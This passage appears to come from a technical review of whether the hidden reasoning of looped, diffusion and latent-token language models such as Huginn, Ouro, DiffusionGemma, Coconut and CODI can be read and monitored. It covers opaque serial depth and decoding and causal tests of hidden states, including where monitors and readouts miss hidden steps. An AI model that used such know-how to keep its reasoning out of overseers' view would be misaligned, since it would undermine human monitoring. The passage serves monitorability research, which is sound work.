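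### How much a token and a hidden state can carry

The construction by Saunshi and colleagues turns every hidden step into a choice of token from the vocabulary, which a real looped model doesn't have to do. A choice among 50,000 tokens carries at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. A hidden state of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each occupies 32,768 bits, about the most that 2,100 tokens could carry.

The second figure, however, measures storage, not how much information the model uses. Many of the numbers may be redundant, or may vary in ways that don't affect later layers.

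Better performance is indirect evidence that a model uses at least some of the extra room. Wang and colleagues trained full-bandwidth transformers with a billion parameters, which feed the previous hidden state back into the model along with the written token. These models matched or came close to ordinary transformers trained on about 1.5 times as much text, although their training passed some of the text through the model more than once. In some tests they also wrote shorter reasoning. These results don't show how many bits of the hidden channel the model uses or whether people could understand them.

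### Several candidates in one state

A hidden state can also represent several possibilities at once. Suppose the embedding of "left" is (1, 0) and the embedding of "right" is (0, 1). The state (0.6, 0.4) favors "left" but still contains "right", and the next layers can use both. Sampling a token removes this mixture, because the next input has to be either (1, 0) or (0, 1).

A transcript that prints only the most likely word at each step would show just "left". Printing the alternatives helps, but it can still lose the connections between words at different steps. If a model gives similar probabilities to "New York" and "Los Angeles", the list for the first position would contain "New" and "Los", and the list for the second would contain "York" and "Angeles". The lists don't show which first word goes with which second word, so they don't rule out "New Angeles".

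Something like this happens in DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model that drafts a block of text all at once and then revises the whole block repeatedly. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked it how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. At the third step, its predictions were a roughly equal mixture of two versions of the text, one with a one-digit answer and the other with a two-digit answer, most likely 12. The extra digit pushed all the later words one place to the right. By the fourth step, the model had settled on a one-digit answer. It first gave 9, then corrected this to 8 once it had filled in the reasoning.

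Engels and colleagues compare this to a search that keeps several candidates at once, and they expect it would be hard for a monitor to reconstruct those candidates from intermediate predictions. They caution that the example only shows the model holding two possible layouts of a sentence, which is far less than pursuing two different plans.

### Opaque serial depth

Channel size limits how much information can pass from one step to the next. The argument that a model needs to write out its reasoning depends instead on how many steps the model can take in a row before it has to produce readable text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, March 2026) expresses this limit as a number.

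The definition of opaque serial depth treats a model as a circuit, a network of simple operations that each take at most two numbers. People mark the points in the circuit that they can interpret, including the input and the output. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between marked points that doesn't pass through another one. Only operations that need the result of the one before add to the depth, so operations that can happen in parallel count once.

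Different circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one. It excludes enormous circuits, because otherwise a table listing the answer to every input would make any model look shallow. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the shallowest circuit for a large model, so researchers write down one circuit that computes the same function and measure its depth, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth.

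Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, for a depth of 1 + 1 = 2.
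- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights, adds the products in two rounds and applies the function again, for a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them, for a depth of 1 + 2 = 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

The same method works for a real language model. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. In the other four, attention covers the whole context, and each layer has a depth of 181 at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. The embedding, final rescaling and output layer together add 48, so the bound is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

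If the model writes a chain of thought, each token counts as a readable point and the depth count restarts there. A chain of 1,000 tokens therefore leaves the bound on opaque depth at 4,490. If the same model instead used Coconut's method of feeding back hidden states, repeated it 1,000 times, and people couldn't interpret those states, the bound would be about 4.5 million.

Depth matters because some problems seem to need it. Under widely believed conjectures, certain planning problems have no shallow circuit of reasonable size, so a model with little depth would have to work through the hard cases in writing. With a large bound on a model's depth, this argument no longer shows that the planning would have to appear in the text, but that doesn't mean the model uses its depth to plan.

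Being able to read a model's intermediate text is not enough to explain its computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a model whose first intermediate text is "The answer is 8" and whose next is "The answer is 7". A reader can see that the model changed its guess, but would have to investigate further to find out why.

### A rule for what counts as readable

The definition leaves it to people to decide which points to mark. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, try to settle this with a rule about how developers build the model. They wrote the paper at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and they want a measure that developers could calculate and report before training a model. A point counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

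- The model first learned to produce text there, or other material people can understand, such as code or images.
- Its possible outputs are still the ones it started with, so developers haven't added new symbols or hidden states.
- Developers haven't changed the model to treat those outputs as a code for some other kind of data.

Sheffield and colleagues call the result NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. The rule doesn't account for how ordinary later training changes the text, so a chain of thought that reinforcement learning has turned into gibberish still counts as readable. A low NLS depth therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the model's reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation so that the measure doesn't require the finished model, and they recommend using it alongside direct tests of monitorability.

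They also let each operation in the circuit be any function of two 32-bit values, which reduces the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954. Depths from the two papers are therefore not comparable, although ratios within one method are still informative.

For a standard transformer with L layers, hidden states of d numbers and a context of S tokens, they give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

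with both logarithms rounded up. Take a model with 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per hidden state and a context of about a million tokens. Its depth is 60 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 5,340. Doubling the context adds only 60, and doubling the size of the hidden states adds 240. Running all the layers twice adds another 5,340.

This is why ordinary growth in model size has increased depth so little. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with a written chain of thought whose depth was above 17,000, and they estimate that depth would double only every three to four years on current trends. They couldn't calculate depth for closed models, though OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Looping a whole model twice adds as much depth at once as years of ordinary growth.

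NLS depth can still be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's is unusually high because each of its 61 layers runs two long rescaling procedures, which add 12,200 to the total across all layers. Each procedure works on 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it could hardly contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. They are more concerned about Kimi-K3, whose higher depth comes from layers that pass a compressed hidden state from one token to the next.

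The depth of a looped model's hidden computation depends on what each loop can read. If a loop reads only what the same loop stored for earlier tokens, as in Zhou and Lu's construction, the results of the last loop have to pass through a written token before the first loop can use them. The depth is then that of one loop times the number of loops. If loops share their stored results, the first loop for a new token can continue from the last loop's results for the previous token. Hidden computation can then run through the whole text, growing deeper with every token. Geiping and colleagues, the developers of Huginn, have proposed a shared cache of this kind.

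The full-bandwidth transformer has the same property. Wang and colleagues point out that its total chain of computation is no longer than an ordinary transformer's. But an ordinary transformer's chain has to pass through a written token at every step, while the full-bandwidth model has a second path, through the hidden state, that bypasses the text. If the 60-layer model above worked this way, its NLS depth after 1,000 tokens would be over 5 million, even though all of those tokens would be readable.

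The two papers disagree about designs that replace the sampled token with a probability-weighted mixture of several tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count the mixtures as readable, because they consist of ordinary tokens and because experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that only a few lines of reasoning matter in practice. Under the rule of Sheffield and colleagues, a mixture is a new kind of output, so 1,000 mixtures in a row multiply the depth by 1,000. Both papers give reasons for their choice, but the calculation can't show which is right.

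### How a judgment about readability changed DiffusionGemma's depth

DiffusionGemma shows most clearly how much depends on that choice. The model starts from a block of random tokens and revises it up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes along the current draft and, for each position, a vector that averages the embeddings of the possible tokens, weighted by their probability. People can read the draft but can't directly read the vectors.

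Engels and colleagues used the method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues to calculate DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth under two assumptions about its vectors. If the vectors are opaque, the 48 revisions form one long hidden computation, and the bound is 608,016. If they are interpretable, the count restarts after each revision, and the bound is 23,571. These bounds are 28.6 and 1.1 times the bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model on which DiffusionGemma is based. The weights and the computation are identical in both cases. The 608,016 bound is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions.

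To find out which figure was more appropriate, Engels and colleagues limited the information the vectors could carry. At each position, they kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens and made all the others equal. When they kept only tokens with a probability above 3%, the model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests were roughly unchanged. The vectors can hold far more information, but the model evidently didn't need it on these tests.

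Engels and colleagues then looked at which tokens remained, using 800 prompts from real users. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled a word that ended up at most ten positions away. So the vectors mostly carried guesses about the text. But this result depended on the cutoff. Keeping the eight most likely tokens at each position also preserved performance, though many of those tokens had no clear connection to the final text, and they couldn't rule out that some of them carried hidden reasoning.

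Even when the intermediate drafts are readable, the final text can leave out steps the model used. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units digit. When it succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the following numbers and only then replaced it, so the finished answer didn't show the digit those numbers depended on. On the standard monitoring tests, DiffusionGemma's final text was still about as informative as Gemma 4's, perhaps because the model writes long answers as several blocks in order.

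Sheffield and colleagues still class DiffusionGemma as having high depth, because the vectors aren't text and the model never learned to produce them as text. They accept that researchers can often work out what the vectors contain, but they doubt that this can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and they expect it to work less well on larger models.

DiffusionGemma's vectors may also be unusually easy to read, because they are averages of token embeddings and so stay close to the vocabulary by design. Ouro and Huginn pass their hidden states from one loop to the next without this averaging. Treating those states as readable, and so discounting the depth that looping adds, would require comparable evidence from the looped models. One test would be to replace the state between loops with a few tokens and check whether the model still works.

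## Decoding looped layers into words

A looped model could in theory work through a chain of reasoning in its hidden states. Researchers have tested whether trained models do this by turning the states into words after each loop and looking for intermediate results. In Huginn, they found mostly candidate answers. Some small looped models do compute and use intermediate results, but a state can also contain a readable value that the model no longer uses.

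### Looking for an intermediate result in Huginn

Lu and colleagues gave Huginn 2,000 questions about three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) * 2. They used a system message to tell the model to return only the final answer and included four examples with answers but no working, so Huginn had to do any intermediate work in its loops. They ran 16 loops, which took each state through 68 layers.

Huginn answered only 19% of the questions correctly. Lu and colleagues therefore looked for hidden steps in 67 questions that it answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. For 2 * 3 + 1, these are 6 and 7. After each loop, they ranked every token in the vocabulary by its score and recorded the ranks of the two digits. If the model computed the 6 first and then used it, the 6 should rise in the ranking before the 7.

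Instead, both digits climbed quickly in the first few loops, with the final answer generally ahead. Around the sixth loop, the two switched places in most examples. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may have been using the intermediate result to revise its answer, but they did not test this.

They also tracked the word "the" for comparison, but this is a weak control because any digit would probably have climbed past "the" after four examples with numerical answers. An unrelated digit would have better tested whether the 6 rose because Huginn had computed it.

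The readouts also depended heavily on the layer. With the logit lens, the token that Huginn eventually chose dropped far down the ranking at the fourth layer of every loop. With the coda lens, which adds Huginn's two final layers, it ranked high at the fourth layer and low at most of the others. Lu and colleagues used the third layer for the logit lens and the fourth for the coda lens because these agreed best with the final prediction. This made the results easier to read but favored states that already resembled the answer. The remaining layers showed no sign of hidden steps either.

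Adding loops improved Huginn's accuracy much less than writing out the reasoning did. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, its accuracy without written steps rose from 3.11% with 4 loops to 4.93% with 32, and did not improve further with up to 256. With written steps and 64 loops, it scored 24.87% under strict scoring and 38.13% under more flexible scoring.

Ouro gains more from looping. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, found that Ouro-1.4B solved 23% of GSM8K problems without written steps when run with four loops, and 6.5% with one. The second loop accounted for nearly all of this improvement and also raised scores on tests with no arithmetic, so the gain may not come from hidden calculation steps.

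Lu and colleagues found little evidence of a readable chain of thought in Huginn, but they don't rule out one too subtle or spread out for their readouts to detect.

### An answer that changes from wrong to right

Von Busch (2026) is more optimistic about the same model in *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*. Von Busch did the work in a 30-hour research sprint organized by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

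In the main example, von Busch asked Huginn to add 732 and 359 and used the coda lens to find the most likely token after each of 32 loops. Huginn correctly answered 1091, one digit at a time. For the third digit, the most likely token changed from 0 to 9 between loops 22 and 23, so with only 16 loops the model would have written the wrong digit. In a logic puzzle about whether a dog named Elf is herbivorous, the probability of the correct answer, "False", also grew over the loops.

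These examples show Huginn refining an answer, with each loop producing a new guess at it. In a sequence of reasoning steps, the model would instead compute intermediate results and use them to reach the answer. For (9 + 8) * 2, the guesses 30, 36 and 34 would be a refinement, while 17 followed by 34 would look like two steps. Even then, the model might have reached 34 without using the 17. If it did use the 17, changing it to 18 should change the answer to 36.

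In written addition, the third digit of 1091 comes from adding 3 and 5 to get 8, then adding a carried 1. If the readout had changed from 8 to 9, it might have reflected the carry being added in a later loop. But 0 is not an intermediate result of that calculation, so it looks like a wrong guess that later loops corrected.

The coda lens also produced the word "adding" for a question about the total number of cakes a bakery sold. Addition is the right operation, but the word could reflect what the question is about.

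Both lenses rely on parts of the model trained to predict the next token, so they would show a refined guess at that token more readily than an 8 stored in some other form. Testing for hidden steps would require changing the states, which von Busch leaves for future work.

### The same stages in every loop

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied how hidden states change from loop to loop, without looking for particular intermediate results. They compared Ouro-1.4B, Huginn, a Llama model converted to use loops, and Parcae, a looped model with 770 million parameters. They measured how far each layer's state was from its state in the 128th loop, using 256 problems from GSM8K. This distance shrank quickly in three of the models, but Ouro's states kept drifting.

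A model can settle even though its state still changes from layer to layer. Suppose the state is a single number and a loop has two layers, one that halves the number and one that adds 1. Starting from 10, the states begin 5, 6, 3, 4, 2, 3, 1.5, 2.5. Over many loops, the first layer's output approaches 1 and the second's approaches 2. Each layer converges to its own fixed point, and the loop settles into repeating the same cycle.

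Such a cycle would explain why Lu and colleagues decoded very different words from neighboring layers, in a pattern that repeated with every loop. Someone who read the layers in order might mistake the changes for new steps in an argument, when the model was repeating the same cycle.

Each loop also tends to repeat the same kinds of processing. In an ordinary transformer, early layers tend to mix information between tokens, while late layers refine the next-token prediction. The middle layers often hold the states most useful to a probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states). Blayney and colleagues tracked these stages by measuring how widely each layer spread its attention, and by testing probes and the logit lens on multiple-choice science questions. In most of the models, each loop went through stages much like those of a comparable ordinary model. The converted Llama repeated only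 the middle stages, because its early and late layers lie outside the loop.

In Ouro's later loops, the logit lens became less accurate in the early layers and recovered toward the end. The model apparently turned its prediction back into a form better suited to further processing, then predicted again. In Huginn, the probes' accuracy rose for about ten loops and then leveled off.

In these respects, a loop resembles another pass through a whole model more than one line of an argument. The loops could still carry out hidden steps, since a repeated procedure can do different work each time, as in long division. But any such steps must happen before the states settle, because after that another loop leaves them unchanged.

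### A readout that fails between loops

The logit lens ignores what the remaining layers will do. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) used a readout that tries to take those layers into account. At each layer, they calculated how a small change in the hidden state would affect the state at a later target layer, then averaged the results over 1,000 passages to get a matrix called the average Jacobian. Multiplying a state by this matrix estimates its contribution at the target, and the output layer turns that estimate into words.

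Ouro-2.6B was given the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". The word "Italy" isn't in the prompt, but the model needs the country to find the currency. In the first loop, the lens gave only words like "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". In the second it gave "Italy", which remained readable in the third and fourth. For an easier question, the answer, "Paris", already ranked first at the end of the first loop.

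This looks much more like a reasoning step than von Busch's changing digit does. But Wang and Reid had to fit a separate lens for each loop to see it. A single lens aimed at the model's final output produced punctuation throughout the first three loops.

The lens could carry "Italy" from the middle of a loop to the end of the same loop, and across 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model without loops. It could not carry the word from loop 2 into loop 3, although other measurements detected it in both. Only about a tenth of the expected signal reached loop 3, too little to distinguish "Italy" from a control word.

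Wang and Reid trace this to Ouro's training, which requires a usable prediction at the end of every loop. They argue that each loop turns its results into a state close to the output vocabulary, which destroys the representation of "Italy". In their account, the next loop then works it out again. But Ouro receives the prompt only once, so whatever loop 3 uses must have been in the state that loop 2 passed on. It might be the clues about a boot-shaped country, or "Italy" itself in a form that an averaged matrix can't decode.

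Wang and Reid tested whether the readable concepts affected Ouro's answer by replacing one with another of the same kind, such as a different country, and checking whether the answer changed to match. When they kept the replacement in place through loops 2, 3 and 4, the answer changed in 38% of 192 trials. When they changed only loop 2, it changed in 21%. In many of the failed trials, the answer matching the replacement rose to a median rank of 7 by the end of loop 2, then fell to 44 by loop 4 as the original answer returned to first place.

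A change to one of Ouro's loops may disappear in the next, whereas an edit to a written reasoning step stays in the text for the model to read.

One readable word can also be a small part of what a state contains. When Wang and Reid removed the direction for a single concept from loop 2, Ouro still gave all 42 answers it had got right before. When they removed the ten directions that best reconstructed each state, it gave only six of the 42. Removing the directions for ten random tokens did much less damage.

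In Huginn, by contrast, when the prompt asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable by the second or third loop and stayed readable through all 16. But each lens worked only for states within about two loops of its target, so the researchers needed several lenses to follow the word.

Huginn worked out "Tokyo" again and again from the prompt, although a list that showed "Tokyo" after every loop would suggest that it had reached a conclusion and stored it. When Wang and Reid stopped feeding the prompt back into the loops halfway through, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 in a single loop, and then to around 40,000, which is no better than chance. When they substituted a different prompt, the output switched to that prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when only the last few loops received the new prompt.

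The Jacobian lens also misses information that a model is holding but not currently using, because it measures influence on the target state. In one test, the models had to retain a list of words. The lens detected an average of 2.4 words in Ouro, and a different counting method detected 4.9. Wang and Reid treat these numbers as limits of the measurement, not of the model's memory.

### What the output layer ignores

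*Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (Sharma and Vu, 2026) examines the overall size of the numbers in a hidden state, which readouts can miss even though it affects later loops. Many models rescale the state to a standard size before the output layer, so multiplying every number in it by 100 leaves the prediction unchanged.

Suppose a state has two numbers, which are the scores of "yes" and "no". Many layers also rescale their input, so a layer will compute the same update for (3, 4) as for (300, 400). It then adds the update to the original state. If the update is (2, 0), the results are:

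| Starting state | First readout | State after the loop | Second readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | no | (5, 4) | yes |
| (300, 400) | no | (302, 400) | no |

The first readouts are identical, including their probabilities, because rescaling makes the two states the same. But the next loop changes the answer in one case and barely affects it in the other.

Sharma and Vu trained looped models with 44 million and 129 million parameters and scored their predictions after each of four loops. The hidden states grew to average lengths of 39,207 and 56,051 when they were rescaled before the output layer, compared with 44 and 77 without rescaling. A penalty for large states also kept them small. So training a model to predict well after every loop doesn't control everything that passes to the next loop.

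Because the states were so large, later loops contributed little. In the smaller model, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 5.58 after one loop and 5.59 after four. Without the rescaling, it improved from 5.14 to 4.94. This is evidence of wasted computation, not hidden reasoning. When Sharma and Vu reset the states to the size they had after the first loop, the predictions hardly changed, so the further growth carried little useful information.

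The output layer of the released Ouro-1.4B is also unaffected by the size of the state. But Ouro rescales its states between loops, which may prevent the runaway growth. Sharma and Vu removed that step from their own models to study the problem.

The hidden state's changing size also distorted an early analysis in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026). Lam-Muir trained a looped model with 30 million parameters on 2,000 invented facts, then tested it on 340 questions that each required a chain of one to ten facts. The hidden state seemed to slow down when the model settled on an answer. The apparent slowdown came from the change in size, and Lam-Muir withdrew the claim.

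The final analysis found that the gap between the scores of the readout's top two tokens typically jumped by 5.8 to 8.0 in a single loop, and the correct answer moved into first place. Lam-Muir calls this jump "ignition". In 96% of cases, the jump was larger than nearly all the changes in loops where the answer came close to first place without reaching it, though there were only 71 such loops to compare with.

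The model needed more loops for questions with longer chains of facts. The answer typically ranked first after one loop for a single fact and after four loops for ten facts, so the model can't have used a separate loop for each fact. The logit lens never showed the intermediate results in order, in any loop or at any chain length. A transcript of the readouts would contain no recognizable reasoning before the answer.

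The experiment doesn't show that the model solved the problem in the loop where the answer appeared. The useful work may have happened earlier, in a form that the output layer doesn't convert into the right words. Lam-Muir also didn't test whether the sudden change has any function in the model. The results come from two training runs with the same random seed.

### Models whose loops do carry out steps

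Studies of readable states in looped language models have mostly covered Huginn and Ouro, as *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) points out. Small models trained on artificial tasks allow stricter tests, because researchers know what every intermediate result should be.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, gave their models a starting entity and a list of relations to follow. In everyday terms, the input might be "Ann, mother, employer", and the model would have to name the employer of Ann's mother. Training rewarded only the final answer.

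One of their models receives the input again in every loop. After each loop, the logit lens always showed the correct intermediate entity at the position where the answer would appear, even on inputs of length 15, though the model had trained only on lengths up to 12. The researchers then replaced the state at that position with one from a different question. The model usually applied the original question's next relation to the new entity. In the example, if the state for Ann's mother were replaced with the state for Bob's father, the model would then name Bob's father's employer.

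This is good evidence of a hidden sequence of steps, because the intermediate results appear in the right order and changing one has the expected effect on the next. Lu and colleagues found no such order in Huginn, and they did not try changing any intermediate results.

A second model receives the input only once, as Ouro does, and moves its intermediate results along the sequence of tokens. Liang and colleagues found that a state in this model could remain readable after it had stopped being useful. After extra loops, the logit lens still identified an entity correctly 96.9% of the time. But when they copied that state to a later position, the model's score for the correct next entity was 0.038, compared with 0.650 for a freshly computed state. Adding one direction to the old state raised the score to 0.698. The lens gave the same word for the fresh and old states, so a transcript would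 not show which one the model could still use.

*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in looped models that had to combine two facts. After the first loop, a readout could often identify the connecting entity almost perfectly, but the hidden state was quite different from that entity's usual embedding, and the models didn't generalize reliably. Intermediate results may also overlap. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) studied a chain of facts and found that signs of the next entity grew while signs of the current one were still present, so no single word would have described the state.

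On other tasks, Liang and colleagues' models gave correct answers without representing all the expected steps. In one, the model repeatedly multiplies a running value by a given number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. If the next multiplier is 10, running values of 3 and 8 both become 31, since 3 × 10 + 1 = 31 and 8 × 10 + 1 = 81, which leaves 31. The model therefore doesn't need to represent which of the two it had. Liang and colleagues found that the early intermediate values in this task were often only weakly readable.

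Someone reading the loops can make two kinds of error. They can take a missing step as proof that the model made a mistake, when it may have found a shortcut. They can also take a correct answer as proof that the model followed the steps a person would have written.

### Why a readable value may not be a reason

A successful readout shows that the hidden state contains enough information to recover a value, but the information may still be there when a readout fails. Merin demonstrated this with a simple case, a digit copied from the question.

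In Ouro-1.4B, an ordinary probe correctly identified the digit from the hidden state at the end of the prompt 15% to 23% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Merin then compared versions of the same question that differed only in that digit, and subtracted what their states had in common. A probe trained on the differences was right 92% to 97% of the time. The original states did contain the digit, but differences between questions had obscured it.

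The same method could detect a color word in an irrelevant sentence. If traces of every input reach the end of the prompt, a probe that appears to find an intermediate result may be computing it from those traces. For example, a probe that decodes "17" from the state for (9 + 8) * 2 might be adding the 9 and the 8 itself, even if the model never did.

Merin tested for this in Ouro-1.4B with word problems of the form a + b − c, such as one where Maya has some stickers, gets more from a friend and then uses a few. The state contained a trace of a + b that copies of the three numbers could not explain. In matching problems where the first step was a subtraction, the trace changed to a − b. But the trace appeared only after the model had started writing its answer, and it accounted for less than 1% of the remaining variation in the state. It could also be a by-product of the answer, since adding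 c back to the answer gives a + b.

Replacing this trace with the one from another problem changed the digit Ouro wrote in about 4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for a random change of the same kind. Replacing the trace of the answer changed the digit in 91% of cases. Merin concludes that a value related to a + b is present, but its use is unresolved.

The difference between information being present in a hidden state and the model using it is clearest in Merin's experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model. The prompt was "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", so the model had to identify the country without writing it. A readout could find the country both at the city's name and at the last word of the prompt. Replacing the state at the city's name with one from a city in another country changed the answer to that country's capital in 82% to 84% of cases. At the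 last word, the readout was 92% to 100% accurate from layer 12 on, but replacing the entire state there had no effect through layer 20.

The same gap appears in much simpler models. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a probe could decode how deeply brackets were nested from the hidden states, but removing that information caused no loss of accuracy on the harder versions of the task.

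A value that does affect the answer may still be a poor account of the model's reasons. Wang and Reid's experiments make it likely that concepts such as "Italy" influence what Ouro writes. But a reader can't tell from the word alone how the model got from a boot to Italy, or what else it took from the prompt. The lens gives separate words, and the reader has to supply the connections. A written step can state a connection, as in "the country shaped like a boot is Italy", and a reader can check whether it is true.

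## Models that feed hidden states back as inputs: decoding and causal tests

Latent-token models such as Coconut and CODI put a hidden state where the next written word would go. Unlike Ouro and Huginn, they learn to do this from worked solutions, so there is more reason to expect their hidden states to resemble written steps. On arithmetic problems, researchers can often recover the intermediate results from these states. On some other tasks, the models mostly give the same answers when researchers remove the hidden states or replace them with those from another question.

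### How Coconut and CODI learn from written steps

Coconut starts as a model that writes its reasoning. Hao and colleagues then removed the written steps from its training examples one at a time, beginning with the first, and put latent tokens (hidden states used as inputs) in their place. With their settings for arithmetic, the examples for (9 + 8) * 2 would change like this:

| Stage | Between the question and the answer |
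|---|---|
| 0 | 9 + 8 = 17, then 17 * 2 = 34 |
| 1 | two latent tokens, then 17 * 2 = 34 |
| 2 | four latent tokens |

At stage 1, the model feeds its hidden state back as input twice in latent mode before it returns to text. The training loss covers only the remaining text.

The procedure trains the latent tokens only to help the model predict the text that follows, so they need not encode "9 + 8 = 17". In this example, that text begins with 17, so a state that makes 17 easy to produce is useful. The gradual schedule was essential. When Hao and colleagues trained a model on the final stage from the start, it solved 14.4% of GSM8K problems, no better than a model trained to answer immediately (16.5%).

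*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the schedule with a teacher and a student, which are the same network given different inputs. Given a question, the teacher learns to write the solution and the answer, while the student produces six latent tokens and learns to give the answer. Both then reach the words "The answer is:". At the colon, training adjusts the student's hidden states in every layer to reduce their average absolute difference from the teacher's. The teacher's state at that point reflects the steps it has just read, so the student's latent tokens have to affect its state in a similar way.

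Shen and colleagues left the last step out of the teacher's solution because the teacher could otherwise copy 34 from "17 * 2 = 34", and its state at the colon would contain little about the earlier work. Including the last step lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 31.7%, and dropping the comparison at the colon instead lowered it to 24.5%. Because the comparison covers only one position, CODI's training doesn't specify what any particular latent token should contain.

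### The gap to written reasoning

The first results came from GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Coconut solved 34.1% of GSM8K problems, about twice as many as a model that answered immediately, while a model that wrote out its steps solved 42.9%. CODI nearly matched written reasoning, solving 43.7% against 44.1% in its own paper's comparison.

The gap opened again in larger models. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, report these accuracies on GSM8K, including a version of CODI trained with SIM-CoT, which adds a decoder that learns to write out each latent token's step:

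| Base model | Written reasoning | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 42.7% | 42.0% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 58.4% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 71.5% | 60.8% | 62.3% | 70.0% |

LOTUS is their own design, and it combines latent tokens with looping. It places six blocks of 25 blank positions after the question, one block for each expected step of the solution. The whole model then processes all 150 positions together, six times. If E stands for the learned starting values of the blanks and f for the model, each loop computes

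h(t) = f(E + h(t − 1)),

while attention gives it access to the question. After the last loop, training applies the output layer to every position and rewards the matching token of the written solution. For (9 + 8) * 2, the first block should predict "9 + 8 = 17" and the second "17 * 2 = 34". A second part of the training rewards the correct answer. When someone uses the model, it writes none of the steps and produces the answer directly from the hidden states.

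Because LOTUS fills in all the steps together, its reasoning phase took 133 milliseconds per problem in the largest model, compared with 339 for written reasoning. When the training solutions were full sentences instead of equations, it was 6.9 times as fast and about as accurate (68.1% against 68.4%). These results come from grade-school mathematics in models of up to 3 billion parameters, so they don't establish that the method would match written reasoning on the long problems people use reasoning models for.

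### Recovering the calculation

Shen and colleagues used the logit lens on CODI's latent tokens and looked for intermediate results among the five most likely words. When CODI answered correctly, the decoded results matched the reference solution in 97.1% of problems with one step, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three. They did not report how often this search would succeed by chance, or what they found when CODI was wrong.

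Dilgren and Wiegreffe filled both gaps in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026). They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, each with six latent tokens. One of their GSM8K problems asks how long Carmen spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The reference solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the top readouts included 30, then 40, then 70, with meaningless tokens in between.

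To check this across the test set, they wrote a search that works backward from the answer. It looks for 70, then for 30 and 40 at earlier positions, and then for the numbers that produce those, using the ten most likely tokens at each position. It ignores the operators, which the readouts rarely contain. When it could also use numbers from the question, the search found a complete valid solution in 93% of the problems that the GPT-2 version of Coconut answered correctly, and in 65% to 71% for the other three models. Solutions taken from unrelated problems appeared only 2% to 8% of the time, even counting the best of five.

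Much of the recovery depends on the numbers in the question. Without them, the recovery rate fell to 65% for the GPT-2 version of Coconut and to between 8% and 17% for the other three models. Those three mostly showed results such as 30 and 40 but not the numbers used to calculate them, so the search had to supply the rest of the equation.

For wrong answers, the search found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that a readable solution can therefore be a sign that the answer is right. But part of the difference between right and wrong answers comes from how the search works. It first looks for the correct answer among the model's ten most likely tokens. This step always succeeds when the model answered correctly, but it succeeded for only about half of the wrong answers, so the search could never find a solution for the other half.

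Their second method needs no reference solution. It takes the likeliest whole number at each latent token and looks for a calculation that would produce it, such as 10 × 3 for 30. It then tests each step three times, each time changing one of those numbers in the question and checking whether the readout changes to match. If Carmen solved six crosswords instead of three, the 30 should become 60. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, 93% of correctly answered problems had a complete solution in which every step passed at least one of its three tests, and 67% had one in which every step passed all three. The rates were up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. In the Llama version of Coconut, they were up to 49 points lower than in the GPT-2 version.

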